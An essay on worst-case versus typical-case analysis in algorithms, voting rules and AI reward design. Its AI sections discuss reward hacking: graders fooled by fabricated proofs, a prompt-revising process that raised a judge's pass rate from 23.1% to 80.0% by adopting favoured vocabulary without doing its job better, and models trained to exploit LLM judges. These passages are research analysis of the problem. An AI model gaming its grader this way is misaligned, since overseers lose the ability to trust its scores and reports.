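# Worst-case and typical-case analysis as guides to designing mechanisms and rewards

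## Worst case, typical case and who chooses the case

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report or do into an outcome. For example, an auction turns bids into a winner and a price, and a voting rule turns ballots into an elected candidate. A good outcome depends partly on information the designer lacks, such as what an item is worth to each bidder, and the designer has to get it from people who may benefit from misreporting it.

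Engineers who train AI systems have a closely related problem. They want some quality, such as correct code or an honest answer, that they cannot check directly millions of times, so they use a measurable stand-in. The quality they want is the true reward, and the stand-in is the proxy reward. A grader (a test suite, a learned scoring model, or another AI system acting as judge) computes the proxy, and training changes the system so that its scores rise. A single score loses some differences that matter. In an example from the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a flawed grader can give the same score to a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated one.

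Reward hacking means scoring high on the proxy while doing worse on the intended task or failing it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, includes tampering with the test environment, but also neglecting whatever nobody measures, which need not look like cheating. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled such neglect in 1991, using a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure well. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their model to AI systems and derives the same shift of effort towards what the grader covers.

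Mechanism design and reward design both have discouraging theorems. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under nearly every voting rule, some voter in at least one situation gains by misreporting their preferences. Another theorem shows that almost all proxy rewards are hackable if every possible behaviour is considered. Yet many voting rules work well enough, and companies train useful models with graders they know can be exploited. Whether a designer should worry depends on what these theorems prove and how the bad cases would arise.

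### Three forms of analysis

Write C(x) for the cost of a design in case x, where the cost might be running time, lost revenue or wrong answers.

- Worst-case analysis takes the highest cost over every case in a stated set: max over x of C(x).
- Average-case analysis takes the expected cost when cases follow an assumed probability distribution D: E[C(x)], with x drawn from D.
- Smoothed analysis takes the worst starting case, adds small random noise to it, and then takes the expected cost: max over x of E[C(x + σ‖x‖r)], with r random.

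If a design is judged by payoff rather than cost, its worst case is its lowest payoff, and a designer who picks the design with the highest minimum payoff follows the maxmin rule. Average-case and smoothed analysis are both kinds of typical-case analysis because they weigh cases by how likely they are.

Sorting shows the appeal of worst-case analysis. InsertionSort takes time proportional to n on a list of n items that is already in order, but time proportional to n² in general. MergeSort takes about n log n on any list, so it is better in the worst case. Roughgarden points out in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms* that a good worst-case guarantee spares users from needing to know which inputs matter in their application. But worst-case analysis is pessimistic when performance varies a lot from one input to another.

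The weak point of average-case analysis is its reliance on a chosen input distribution, D. A bound proved for one distribution may be of little use for another. Researchers typically choose the uniform distribution over all inputs, as *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS* (2026), a paper on network algorithms, observes, even though real inputs are rarely uniform.

Spielman and Teng, in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, describe their method as a hybrid of worst-case and typical-case analysis. The number σ sets the size of the noise, and the factor ‖x‖ scales the noise to the size of the input. At σ = 0 the formula reduces to the worst case. With a little noise, an isolated bad input stops mattering because almost all the inputs near it are fine, but a bad region that fills a whole neighbourhood still shows up. The method suits inputs that come from measurements, whose last digits are partly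 noise anyway. A ballot or a line of program code has no last digits to disturb, so anyone who applies the method to elections or coding must first decide what noise would mean there.

### Does it exist, how common is it, will it come up?

People often confuse three questions about a design: whether a bad case exists, what share of cases are bad, and which case will arise in practice. A proof that a bad case exists answers only the first question. An average-case result helps answer the second, under the distribution it assumes. Answering the third requires some account of where cases come from.

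In computer memory, for example, a cache is a small, fast store that holds k blocks of data, called pages. When a program requests a page outside the cache, the system must fetch it and evict another. Roughgarden notes that for every deterministic eviction policy, some sequence of requests misses the cache every time, even though a policy chosen with knowledge of future requests would miss at most one time in k. One such sequence uses k + 1 pages, and each request is for the page missing from the cache. But real programs tend to return to pages they used recently, so evicting the least recently used page works well for them. The worst-case miss rate is 100% for both this policy and its inferior rivals, so it doesn't help an engineer choose between them.

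The share of bad cases can also understate the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give each query a probability p that a language model's response to it will show some unwanted behaviour. They then track the highest p among n queries, the fraction of queries whose p is above a threshold, and the chance that at least one of n responses is bad, which is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p). That last figure can be large while the others are tiny. Suppose every query has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad response. A test of 1,000 queries will then find a failure about 1% of the time, while 100,000 queries in use will produce at least one about 63% of the time.

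Jones and colleagues could forecast some of this from small samples. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which isn't true when someone studies the model and adapts their queries to it.

### Where cases come from

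A case can arise in three ways.

The case can come from a process unrelated to the design, as with measurement errors, hardware faults and the memory requests above. The security writer Schneier, in *Security Engineering*, calls a machine subject to random faults "Murphy's computer", after the law that whatever can go wrong will.

It can come through a self-interested optimizer, which is a person, program or training process that pursues its own objective and neither seeks nor avoids harm to the designer. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) gives an everyday example in which loan applicants open or close credit cards and bank accounts to raise their credit scores without changing their ability to repay. They want the loan, and any loss to the lender is a by-product.

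An adversary who wants the designer to lose can also choose the case. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* considers this kind of opponent in the protocols that computers use to identify users. Someone who can alter messages at will makes the machine give wrong answers at the most inconvenient moment. Security engineers routinely assume such an opponent.

Network designers have used a similar division, with slightly different categories. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) separates selfish machines, which depart from the protocol for their own benefit, from "Byzantine" ones, which depart from it arbitrarily. Broken and malicious machines both count as Byzantine, which is reasonable for an engineer who cannot tell them apart from outside and has to design for both.

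The word "adversarial" needs some care, because much of the literature uses it more broadly. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, list four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal:

- Picking high scores also picks lucky noise.
- Extreme scores lie in a region where the old relationship fails.
- The designer's own intervention severs the causal link.
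- An agent with different goals acts on the measure.

They call the last of these adversarial, and it includes the (possibly apocryphal) story of colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The breeders had nothing against the authorities, so by the definitions here they were self-interested optimizers.

Worst-case analysis takes a maximum over x, which can be defined without an opponent. But a designer who plans around that maximum acts as though somebody had studied the design and picked the case to defeat it. Roughgarden considers this a rather paranoid way to think about a computational problem outside security. He is surely right about memory requests. Loan applicants are a harder case, because they do study the lender's rule, though not in order to defeat it.

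### One flaw in 10,000 outputs

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a system's possible outputs has a flaw, and the grader mistakenly scores flawed outputs above all sound ones. If we draw n outputs independently and keep the highest-scoring one, the probability that all n draws miss the flaw is 0.9999ⁿ, so the chosen output is flawed with probability 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

This is a special case of an exact formula in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). If no two outputs tie, a given output wins with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that one draw scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that the draw scores lower. The formula also covers an equally rare flaw with a median score.

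| How the output comes about | Flaw with the top score | Flaw with a middling score |
|---|---|---|
| One random draw | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Best of 10 draws | 0.1% | 0.0002% |
| Best of 10,000 draws | 63% | practically 0 |
| Best of 100,000 draws | 99.995% | practically 0 |
| Self-interested optimizer that knows every score | 100% | 0% |
| Adversary that knows of the flaw and picks the output | 100% | 100% |

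Every row has a bad case, and 1 in 10,000 outputs is bad. The rows differ only in how an output is reached.

The 63% doesn't depend on motive, because the selecting program only compares numbers and keeps the largest. The essay *Optimization Amplifies* makes the same point about optimization in general, that any search for extremes turns small probabilities into large ones. A company that uses all 10,000 outputs has the same 63% chance of at least one flawed output, but nearly all the others are sound. If it keeps only the top scorer, there is a 63% chance that the one output it uses is flawed.

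Wahi reports a real instance of such blind exploitation. An automated process was revising the standing instructions of a language model system, and one revision adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured. The judge then passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, did not change. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes more generally that the gap between proxy and true quality is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. The table supports this for flaws that the grader overrates, but not for the middling flaw, which an adversary would choose and a score-seeker would pass over.

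More search can raise true reward before lowering it. Wahi works through a system with five possible outputs, in which the grader's errors favour two rare and poor ones. The true reward of a random draw is about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping the highest-scoring of several draws raises it to about 0.68, because the grader is still right about the common outputs, but with many more draws it falls towards 0.10. If the grader's largest error instead favours the most common output, true reward falls from the second draw onwards. Wahi therefore distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward that an optimizer could find from the gap that a particular search does find.

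Training searches differently from picking the best of n, and it can miss a flaw that selection would find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, with other language models as judges. Before training, 19 of its 174,760 responses, about 1 in 9,200, belonged to types that can fool such judges. One run from this natural starting point sampled 76,800 responses over 300 training steps. Five were of these types, and the model did not learn to exploit the judges. A single lucky reward barely changes a model that learns in small steps from batches of responses. In the runs where the model did learn to exploit the judges, the winning pattern had first been rewarded in between 234 and 804 responses.

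Lyu and colleagues had to plant exploiting responses in the model's earlier training data to get that far. The model then exploited the judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones. In all 12, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it at the start and how often the judge accepted it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in only 6, so an audit of just the judge would have identified the wrong flaw half the time. The evidence comes from short runs of one small model, and a larger model or a longer run may well exploit flaws that this one did not.

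### The learned optimizer

Adversarial analysis is designed to model an adversary. It is less clear whether it is the right model for a capable learned optimizer that pursues its own score without aiming to break the proxy. If the grader overrates a flaw and the search is wide enough to find it, such an optimizer may reach the same case an adversary would choose. It may also never come near the cases that a worst-case theorem depends on.

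Ten cases from computer science, economics and AI alignment are relevant to the answer. For each one, we need to know what the theorem states, what happened in practice, and what kind of optimizer the design faced.

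## The simplex method: slow in theory, fast in use

The simplex method is the standard example of an algorithm that is very slow in the worst case but fast in practice. It solves linear programs, which are problems of choosing values for d variables to maximize one weighted sum while keeping n other weighted sums within limits. For example, a bakery might choose how many loaves and cakes to bake to maximize profit with limited flour and oven time. In symbols, the task is to maximize c·x subject to Ax ≤ b, where x is the list of variables, c lists the profit on each, and each row of A and b gives one limit.

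The points that satisfy every limit form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces, straight edges and corners. Normally at least one corner has the highest value. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in the 1940s, starts at one corner, moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a higher value, and repeats this until no neighbour has a higher one. Because the region has no dents, that last corner has the highest value in the whole region. Often several edges lead to higher values, so the method needs a "pivot rule" for choosing among them.

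A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so a method that visited them all would be too slow when d is large. In practice, the simplex method visits very few corners. Its number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the dimensions of the problem, as Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*. The method routinely solves linear programs with millions of variables.

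### A walk through every corner

In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built linear programs on which the method can visit every corner. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, use a version in which the task is to maximize the last variable, x_d, subject to these limits:

- 0 ≤ x_1 ≤ 1
- εx_{j−1} ≤ x_j ≤ 1 − εx_{j−1}, for every j from 2 to d

Here ε lies between 0 and 1/2, and the region is a slightly squashed cube. At each corner, every variable is at either its lower or its upper limit. A step switches one variable from one limit to the other, and any later variables adjust to stay at their own limits. Bland's pivot rule goes through the variables in order and switches the first one whose switch raises x_d. With three variables and ε = 1/4, Bland's rule produces the following walk.

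| Step | Variable switched | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | x_1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | x_2 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| 3 | x_1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | x_3 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 5 | x_1 | 1 | 3/4 | 13/16 |
| 6 | x_2 | 1 | 1/4 | 15/16 |
| 7 | x_1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This path takes seven steps and visits all eight corners, although a single edge joins the first corner to the last. Switching x_3 first would have raised it from 0 to 1 in one step. But under Bland's rule, the method checks x_1 first and switches it because doing so raises x_3 by 1/16.

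Each extra dimension roughly doubles the number of steps. The method visits every corner where the new variable is at its lower limit, crosses to the upper limit, and then visits the matching corners in reverse order, because the upper limit rises as the previous variable falls. If S(d) is the number of steps in d dimensions, then S(d) = 2S(d − 1) + 1, so S(d) = 2^d − 1. With 50 variables and 100 limits, a computer taking a million steps a second would need about 36 years.

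A different pivot rule could take the direct edge, but researchers have since built similar examples that make the method slow under almost every major rule. The best worst-case bound that Bach and Huiberts list for any simplex method is for a randomized one, and it still grows faster than every polynomial.

*Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2018) describes the simplex method, which is slow in theory but fast in use, as perhaps the most famous failure of worst-case analysis. The ellipsoid method was the first algorithm to solve every linear program in polynomial time, so a worst-case ranking puts it above the simplex method, yet it is far slower in practice. An algorithm can have a good worst-case guarantee and still be fast, though. Interior-point methods, which came five years after the ellipsoid method, run in polynomial time and compete with the simplex method in practice.

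### Adding noise

In the 1970s and 1980s researchers proved polynomial average-case bounds for the simplex method, but their random linear programs lacked the recognizable structure of real ones. Spielman and Teng developed smoothed analysis to address this. In their model an adversary picks any linear program, scaled so that each row of A together with its entry in b has length at most 1. Every entry of A and b then receives independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Spielman and Teng proved that the simplex method's expected running time is at most polynomial in n, d and 1/σ.

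Their proof uses a pivot rule that follows the region's shadow, which is its projection onto a plane. The shadow is a polygon, and the method moves along its boundary, so it takes no more steps than the polygon has corners. A polygon turns through 360 degrees in total, so one with a million corners turns by less than 0.0004 degrees per corner on average. Having that many corners requires extremely precise alignment between the region's faces. Noise ruins this alignment, and each step then usually makes real progress along the boundary. Roughgarden calls this the hard part of the proof.

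Without its constants and logarithms, the first polynomial was σ^−30 · d^55 · n^86. For 10 variables, 20 limits and σ = 0.05, that gives about 10^206 steps. Yet there are at most 184,756 corners, because each corner is a point where 10 of the 20 limits hold exactly. Nobody could use the formula to forecast a running time, but it showed that the growth is polynomial.

Bach and Huiberts later found a simplex method with a far tighter bound of σ^−1/2 · d^11/4 · (log n)^7/4, again without the constant, or roughly 17,000 steps in the same example. Their main change was to choose one of the two directions that define the shadow's plane at random, so the algorithm supplies some of the randomness itself. They also proved that, under any pivot rule, some noisy programs with a vast number of limits require a number of steps that grows as σ^−1/2, up to a logarithmic factor. Noise 100 times smaller makes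 both bounds about 10 times larger, so there is little room left to improve how the upper bound depends on σ.

### Whether real inputs are noisy

A sharper bound helps only if the model describes the inputs people actually have, and Bach and colleagues argue that it doesn't. In most real linear programs, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in A are non-zero, but Spielman and Teng's noise makes every entry non-zero. The theorem fails if the noise changes only the entries that were already non-zero. The bad inputs are less fragile than the usual account of smoothed analysis suggests. The Klee–Minty walk survives even if every ε in it has a different value, so Bland's rule still takes exponentially many steps when ε is near 1/4 and the noise on the non-zero entries is moderate.

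The noise also does not look like measurement error. In a standard test problem called PILOT4, one constraint has coefficients such as −15.79081 and −8.598819, which look like rough measurements. Yet changing each of these independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate the constraint by 150% on average. Presumably, independent noise destroys relationships among the coefficients. Software manuals also tell users to supply numbers as precisely as possible because rounding can slow the solver, whereas the smoothed bound on the number of steps falls as noise increases.

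Bach and colleagues respond with what they call by-the-book analysis, in which researchers find out how an algorithm runs in practice before choosing their assumptions. They read textbooks, source code and manuals for simplex software and interviewed developers. They found that every major modern solver deliberately adds small random amounts to the limits in b. Solvers accept answers that break a limit by about one part in a million, and the added amounts are of similar size. The noise in the new model therefore reflects what the software does, and it doesn't change A, so sparse problems stay sparse.

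Under these assumptions, they proved a polynomial bound. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the expected number of steps grows no faster than d · √(d · ln n · M/η), where η is the size of the perturbations and M is the region's average width over all directions. The width can be estimated. In one large benchmark collection, most problems had a region narrower than the diagonal of a unit cube with the same number of dimensions. In an older collection, widths seldom exceeded a million.

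This explanation is much better than the original, but still loose. For 1,000 variables, 2,000 limits and a typical width, the formula without its constant gives several billion steps, while experience suggests a few thousand. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and the shadow rule, which was chosen to keep the mathematics manageable.

### Shortest paths that are too long

The Klee–Minty examples did not rule out a better pivot rule, because they had a short route to the best corner that Bland's rule did not take. Whether a short route always exists depends on the region's diameter, the number of edges needed to connect its two most distant corners. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter never exceeds n − d, where n is the number of faces and d is the number of dimensions. A cube meets this bound exactly, with 6 faces, 3 dimensions and a diameter of 3. Francisco Santos found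 a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded the bound by only about 5%. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in n and d bounds every diameter.

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found proof that this conjecture is also false, as Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. A public online collaboration that Kalai ran in 2010 had failed to settle the problem. The proof, which has a certificate from the proof checker Lean, constructs regions whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. The diameters still grow that fast even when a single step may cut across a low-dimensional face instead of following an edge.

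If the method starts at one end of such a path and the best corner is at the other, every pivot rule needs at least as many steps as the shortest path has edges, even if the rule is designed with the best corner already known. A simplex method that visits only exact corners therefore cannot run in polynomial time on every input.

The new result doesn't affect everyday use of the simplex method. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, a co-author of both 2025 papers on the method, passes on an AI system's estimate that the smallest region in the construction has 10 to the power 10^19 dimensions. She gives more weight to how real solvers work. They perturb the limits and accept small violations instead of sticking to exact corners, so the long path in the original region need not exist in the region they search. Huiberts thinks the new result and the by-the-book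 bound together prove that perturbation speeds up the simplex method.

OpenAI also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming the same day. The number of arithmetic operations such an algorithm needs is bounded by a polynomial in n and d alone, whereas the bound for the ellipsoid method also depends on how many digits the numbers in A, b and c have. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the new algorithm is deterministic and answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of great open problems in mathematics.

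So in one day the known worst case got better for linear programming and worse for the simplex method. Neither result gives a company reason to change its scheduling software. The ellipsoid method shows that a polynomial bound can reveal little about speed in practice, and the new algorithm will have to be tested on real problems before anyone can compare it with existing solvers.

### Two cache policies with the same worst case

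Worst-case analysis ranked the methods for solving linear programs wrongly, and it gives no ranking of cache policies because they can all be driven to a 100% miss rate. Roughgarden's lecture notes *CS264* (2017) compare two policies on a cache that holds four pages. "First in, first out" (FIFO) evicts the page that has been in the cache longest, and "least recently used" (LRU) evicts the page that has gone longest without a request.

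Suppose memory holds four pages and a program requests pages a, b, c, d, d, a, e and f. When e and f arrive, FIFO evicts a and b, while LRU keeps a, which the program has just used, and evicts b and c. LRU therefore does better if the next request is for a, and FIFO does better if it is for c. Each policy does better on some sequences, but LRU is clearly better on those that real programs produce.

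Susanne Albers and colleagues expressed that advantage without assuming a probability distribution. As Roughgarden explains, they consider only sequences in which any w consecutive requests involve at most f(w) different pages, where f grows more slowly than w. These sequences resemble real ones, and the analysis takes the worst case among them. For every cache size and every f of a suitable shape, no deterministic policy has a lower worst-case miss rate than LRU, and for some choices FIFO does strictly worse. If f(w) is the square root of w, rounded up, LRU with a cache of 10,000 pages misses on at most 1% of requests.

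Roughgarden therefore criticizes only some uses of worst-case analysis. He credits it with half a century of useful new algorithms, rates it as middling for choosing between algorithms, and thinks it is hardly meant to predict performance. He thinks it best suits general-purpose code, such as the default sorting routine of a new programming language.

### Keys chosen to collide

People who use linear programming to schedule deliveries have no reason to choose inputs that slow down the solver. But software on the internet takes inputs from anyone, including attackers, who can slow down a hash table by choosing keys that collide.

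A hash table stores items in slots. A hash function computes a slot number from each item's key, such as a name, so the program can look in one slot instead of searching the whole table. Two keys that land in the same slot collide, and the program has to compare them. If 10,000 keys fall at random into 10,000 slots, adding them all takes about 5,000 comparisons. If they all fall into one slot, the program compares each new key with every earlier one, making nearly 50 million comparisons in total. The usual analysis of hash tables assumes random data, and the chance that random data would put all the keys in one slot is about 1 in 10^39,996.

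An attacker who knows the hash function can cause collisions on purpose. Java's standard hash function for text gives "Aa" and "BB" the same value, and any two strings made by joining the same number of these blocks also share a value. Joining fourteen blocks gives 2^14, or 16,384, different keys that all collide.

In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed that such attacks work on real software, including the Perl programming language and the Squid web proxy. They also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intruders, using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. After six minutes, Bro was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic.

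The average-case bound for hash tables assumes random keys, and it remained true during the attack. Programmers had been able to rely on it because ordinary keys were close enough to random. The attacker instead chose keys that forced the program to handle a case too rare ever to occur by chance. Crosby and Wallach's attacker is an adversary in the strict sense, someone whose aim is to slow the program down.

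Crosby and Wallach proposed that the program pick its hash function at random from a suitable family and keep the choice secret, instead of relying on the keys to be random. In a "universal" family, any two different keys collide with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of slots. With 10,000 keys in 10,000 slots, the expected number of colliding pairs is then at most about 5,000, the same as for random keys. This bound holds even for the worst set of keys, provided the attacker chooses them without knowing the function. An attacker who worked out the function, perhaps by timing the program's responses, could force collisions again.

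The perturbations in simplex software work in a similar way, although developers added them for speed, not security. The solver draws them at random after the user has fixed the problem. Bach and colleagues' bound holds for even the worst problem that meets their scaling assumptions, so it would cover such a problem from a malicious user who could not predict the random numbers.

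## Voting rules: nearly all can be manipulated

Voters who misreport their preferences normally want to elect a winner they prefer, not to break the election. This makes them self-interested optimizers rather than adversaries, even though they choose a voting rule's inputs much as Crosby and Wallach's attacker chose the keys for a hash table.

### One manipulable profile is enough

A profile is a full set of ballots, with one ranking of the candidates from each voter. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) studied rules that turn every possible profile into a single winner without using chance. They proved that such a rule is manipulable whenever it meets two conditions:

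- At least three candidates can win, each under some profile.
- The result does not depend on one voter's ranking alone, so the rule is not a dictatorship.

A voting rule f is manipulable if, for some profile x of the voters' true rankings, some voter i can replace their true ranking xᵢ with a false ranking y and get a winner they prefer to the honest winner f(x).

*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives an example with two voters and four candidates. It uses the Borda rule, which here awards 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last.

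| Ballot | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter: a, b, c, d | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second voter, honest: c, a, d, b | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **2** | **4** | **1** |
| Second voter, misreporting: c, d, b, a | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **New total** | **3** | **3** | **4** | **2** |

Candidate a wins if both voters rank the candidates honestly. The second voter's favourite is c, followed by a, and this voter can get c elected by ranking a last.

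Under plurality, the candidate with the most first-place votes wins. Suppose 4 voters support A, 4 support B and 1 supports C, and ties go to the candidate whose name comes first alphabetically. A wins, but if C's supporter prefers B to A, they can vote for B instead, and B wins 5 to 4. If A had led B by one vote, that voter could only have forced a tie, which A would have won.

The theorem applies only when there are at least three candidates. With two, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The theorem also assumes that voters may have any ranking, just as the theorem on hackable proxy rewards considers every possible behaviour. Lying can stop being useful when preferences are more limited. For example, suppose five people are choosing a room temperature, each wants it as close as possible to their own ideal, and the rule picks the middle of the five requests. Someone whose ideal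 is below the middle cannot lower the result by asking for less, and asking for more can only raise it. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) lists restricted preferences and payments as the two best-known ways around the theorem.

The theorem guarantees at least one manipulable profile but does not establish how many there are. With 1,000 voters and 4 candidates, there are 24^1000 profiles (about 10^1380), and a rule counts as manipulable if one voter has a reason to lie in just one of them.

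### Counting the manipulable profiles

Friedgut and colleagues asked what share of profiles are manipulable. They assumed impartial culture, meaning that voters rank the candidates independently and every ranking is equally likely. This is average-case analysis with a uniform distribution. They note that no such result could hold for every distribution, because one could always choose a distribution that produces only non-manipulable profiles.

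Some rules are almost dictatorships and have very few manipulable profiles, so any lower bound on how often manipulation succeeds has to depend on how far a rule is from being one. Let ε be the smallest share of profiles on which the winner would have to change to make the rule a dictatorship or limit it to two possible winners. Friedgut and colleagues showed that, with three candidates and a neutral rule (one that treats all candidates alike), a randomly chosen voter who replaces their ranking with a random one gains with probability at least a constant times ε²/n, where n is the number of voters. Without neutrality, ε² becomes ε⁶ and the constant is extremely small.

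Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, proved a version for neutral rules with q candidates, where q is at least 4. In their version, ε is the distance from a dictatorship alone. The share of manipulable profiles is at least

10⁻⁴ · ε² · n⁻³ · q⁻³⁰.

The proof treats profiles as points in a network and links two profiles if they differ in only one voter's ballot. Many links cross the border between profiles where A wins and profiles where B wins, and many others cross the border between C and D. The proof draws a path from each link of the first kind to each link of the second. Somewhere the path has to leave one border for the other, and at least three winners are possible near that place. By the original theorem, there is a manipulable profile there. There are many paths, and only a limited number can share any one manipulable profile, so there must be many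 such profiles.

The guaranteed share is still tiny. With 1,000 voters and 4 candidates, n³ is 10⁹ and q³⁰ is about 10¹⁸, so even at ε = 1 the guaranteed share is only about 10⁻³¹. The same paper has a simpler bound that uses factorials instead of the high power of q. It gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ here and is the stronger bound for up to 19 candidates.

*A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed the requirement that the rule treat candidates alike. A rule that treats all voters alike cannot always meet that requirement. With 1,000 voters and 4 candidates, for example, the ballots can be perfectly balanced among the candidates, and the rule then has to favour a particular candidate or a particular voter. Some ballots also include people who cannot win, such as a dead man who received 828 votes for the New York State Senate in 2010. Without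 the requirement, the lower bound on the share of ballot profiles that can be manipulated is ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ n⁶⁷ k¹⁶⁶) for n voters and k candidates, or about 10⁻³⁴⁰ in the same example. Mossel and Rácz did not try to make the bound tight, because they only wanted to show that the share shrinks no faster than polynomially.

These lower bounds are far below the actual figures for common rules. Under plurality, a single voter can gain from manipulation only when the top two candidates are tied or almost tied, and Friedgut and colleagues note that the share of such profiles shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For 1,000 voters and 4 candidates, a normal approximation gives a share of about 6.5%, some 10³⁰ times the first lower bound. Friedgut and colleagues conclude that manipulation cannot be negligible under any reasonable rule. For elections of ordinary size, the 6.5% figure supports this conclusion much better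 than the theorems do.

### Coalitions and the square root of the electorate

A group can overturn a larger lead than a single voter can. Suppose n voters each toss a fair coin to decide between two leading candidates. The gap between the candidates has a standard deviation of √n votes, which is 100 for 10,000 voters and 1,000 for a million. A coalition much smaller than √n can rarely close the gap, while one much larger nearly always can.

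Procaccia and Rosenschein proved a threshold of this kind for rules that award points by position, such as plurality and Borda. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?* (Xia, 2012) describes how later work extended it to most commonly studied rules. Xia's own theorem applies when the number of candidates is fixed and ballots are drawn independently from any one distribution. In a large electorate of n voters, the number of votes someone must change to get the result they want is almost certainly zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite, meaning that no number is enough.

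The threshold of √n therefore applies to close races. If a million voters split 52% to 48% between two candidates, the gap is about 40,000 votes, and it grows in proportion to the electorate. A coalition of 1,000 cannot overturn it. Xia's theorem doesn't show which of the four cases is most common, or how large an electorate must be before the result holds.

Most of this work assumes that the manipulators know every other ballot. In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012) instead gave ten manipulators the kind of knowledge an intensive survey might provide, in the form of a statistical model learned from 3,000 ballots cast in the Dublin West constituency in 2002. The manipulators then tried to get a chosen candidate elected under the Borda rule in elections with 100 to 1,000 honest voters. They often succeeded if their candidate was one of the two favourites, but much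 less often if the candidate was expected to come fifth.

Lu and colleagues also simulated electorates in which voters' rankings varied around a common order. With a fairly wide spread of opinion and 100 honest voters, the ten manipulators had a 68% chance of changing the result in favour of the second favourite. The chance fell to 25% with 300 honest voters and 5% with 600.

But the damage was small. The winner's Borda score among the honest voters fell on average by little more than 3% in the worst Irish case and by about 4% in the worst simulated one. A candidate whom ten votes can put in first place must already be nearly as popular as the one who would have won under honest voting. This is more reassuring for a group choosing a restaurant than for a public election, where people may care whether the rightful winner took office as well as how satisfied voters are on average.

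### Making manipulation hard to compute

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed a defence that leaves manipulation possible but tries to make it too difficult to work out. They constructed a voting rule for which finding a profitable misreport is NP-hard. No one knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would make a huge class of other problems solvable in polynomial time. Bartholdi and James Orlin then proved the same for the single transferable vote. In its single-winner form, known as instant runoff, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out in each round and those ballots pass to their next choice.

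For a single voter, the difficulty of finding a successful manipulation depends on having many candidates. A voter who knows the other ballots can try all 6 rankings of three candidates, and a computer can try all 3.6 million rankings of ten. Twenty candidates have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. Most elections for a single office have too few candidates for this defence to matter. However, coordinating a coalition can be NP-hard under some rules even with a fixed number of candidates.

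The larger problem is that NP-hardness describes the manipulator's worst case. No fast method works on every profile, unless every problem in NP is easy too, but a designer who wants protection needs manipulation to be hard on nearly every profile. The Klee–Minty examples had made the simplex method look worse than it was. Here a worst-case result made voting rules look safer than they were, because the profiles that are hardest to manipulate are the ones that suit the designer best.

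In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) tested whether complexity is a real barrier to manipulation, since theoretical work had begun to suggest that manipulation is often easy in practice. Friedgut and colleagues describe several average-case studies that also suggested this, but those studies covered only particular families of rules, and only manipulation by coalitions, not by single voters.

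The quantitative theorems also weaken the defence that manipulations are computationally hard to find. Isaksson and colleagues showed that if a randomly chosen voter shuffles four neighbouring candidates in their ranking at random, the probability of gaining shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and candidates grow. They conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely". This claim is rightly modest, because with 1,000 voters and 4 candidates the guaranteed chance per attempt is about 3 × 10⁻⁴². Friedgut and colleagues add that real votes are far from uniformly distributed, and that a few voters might find manipulations easily while most cannot.

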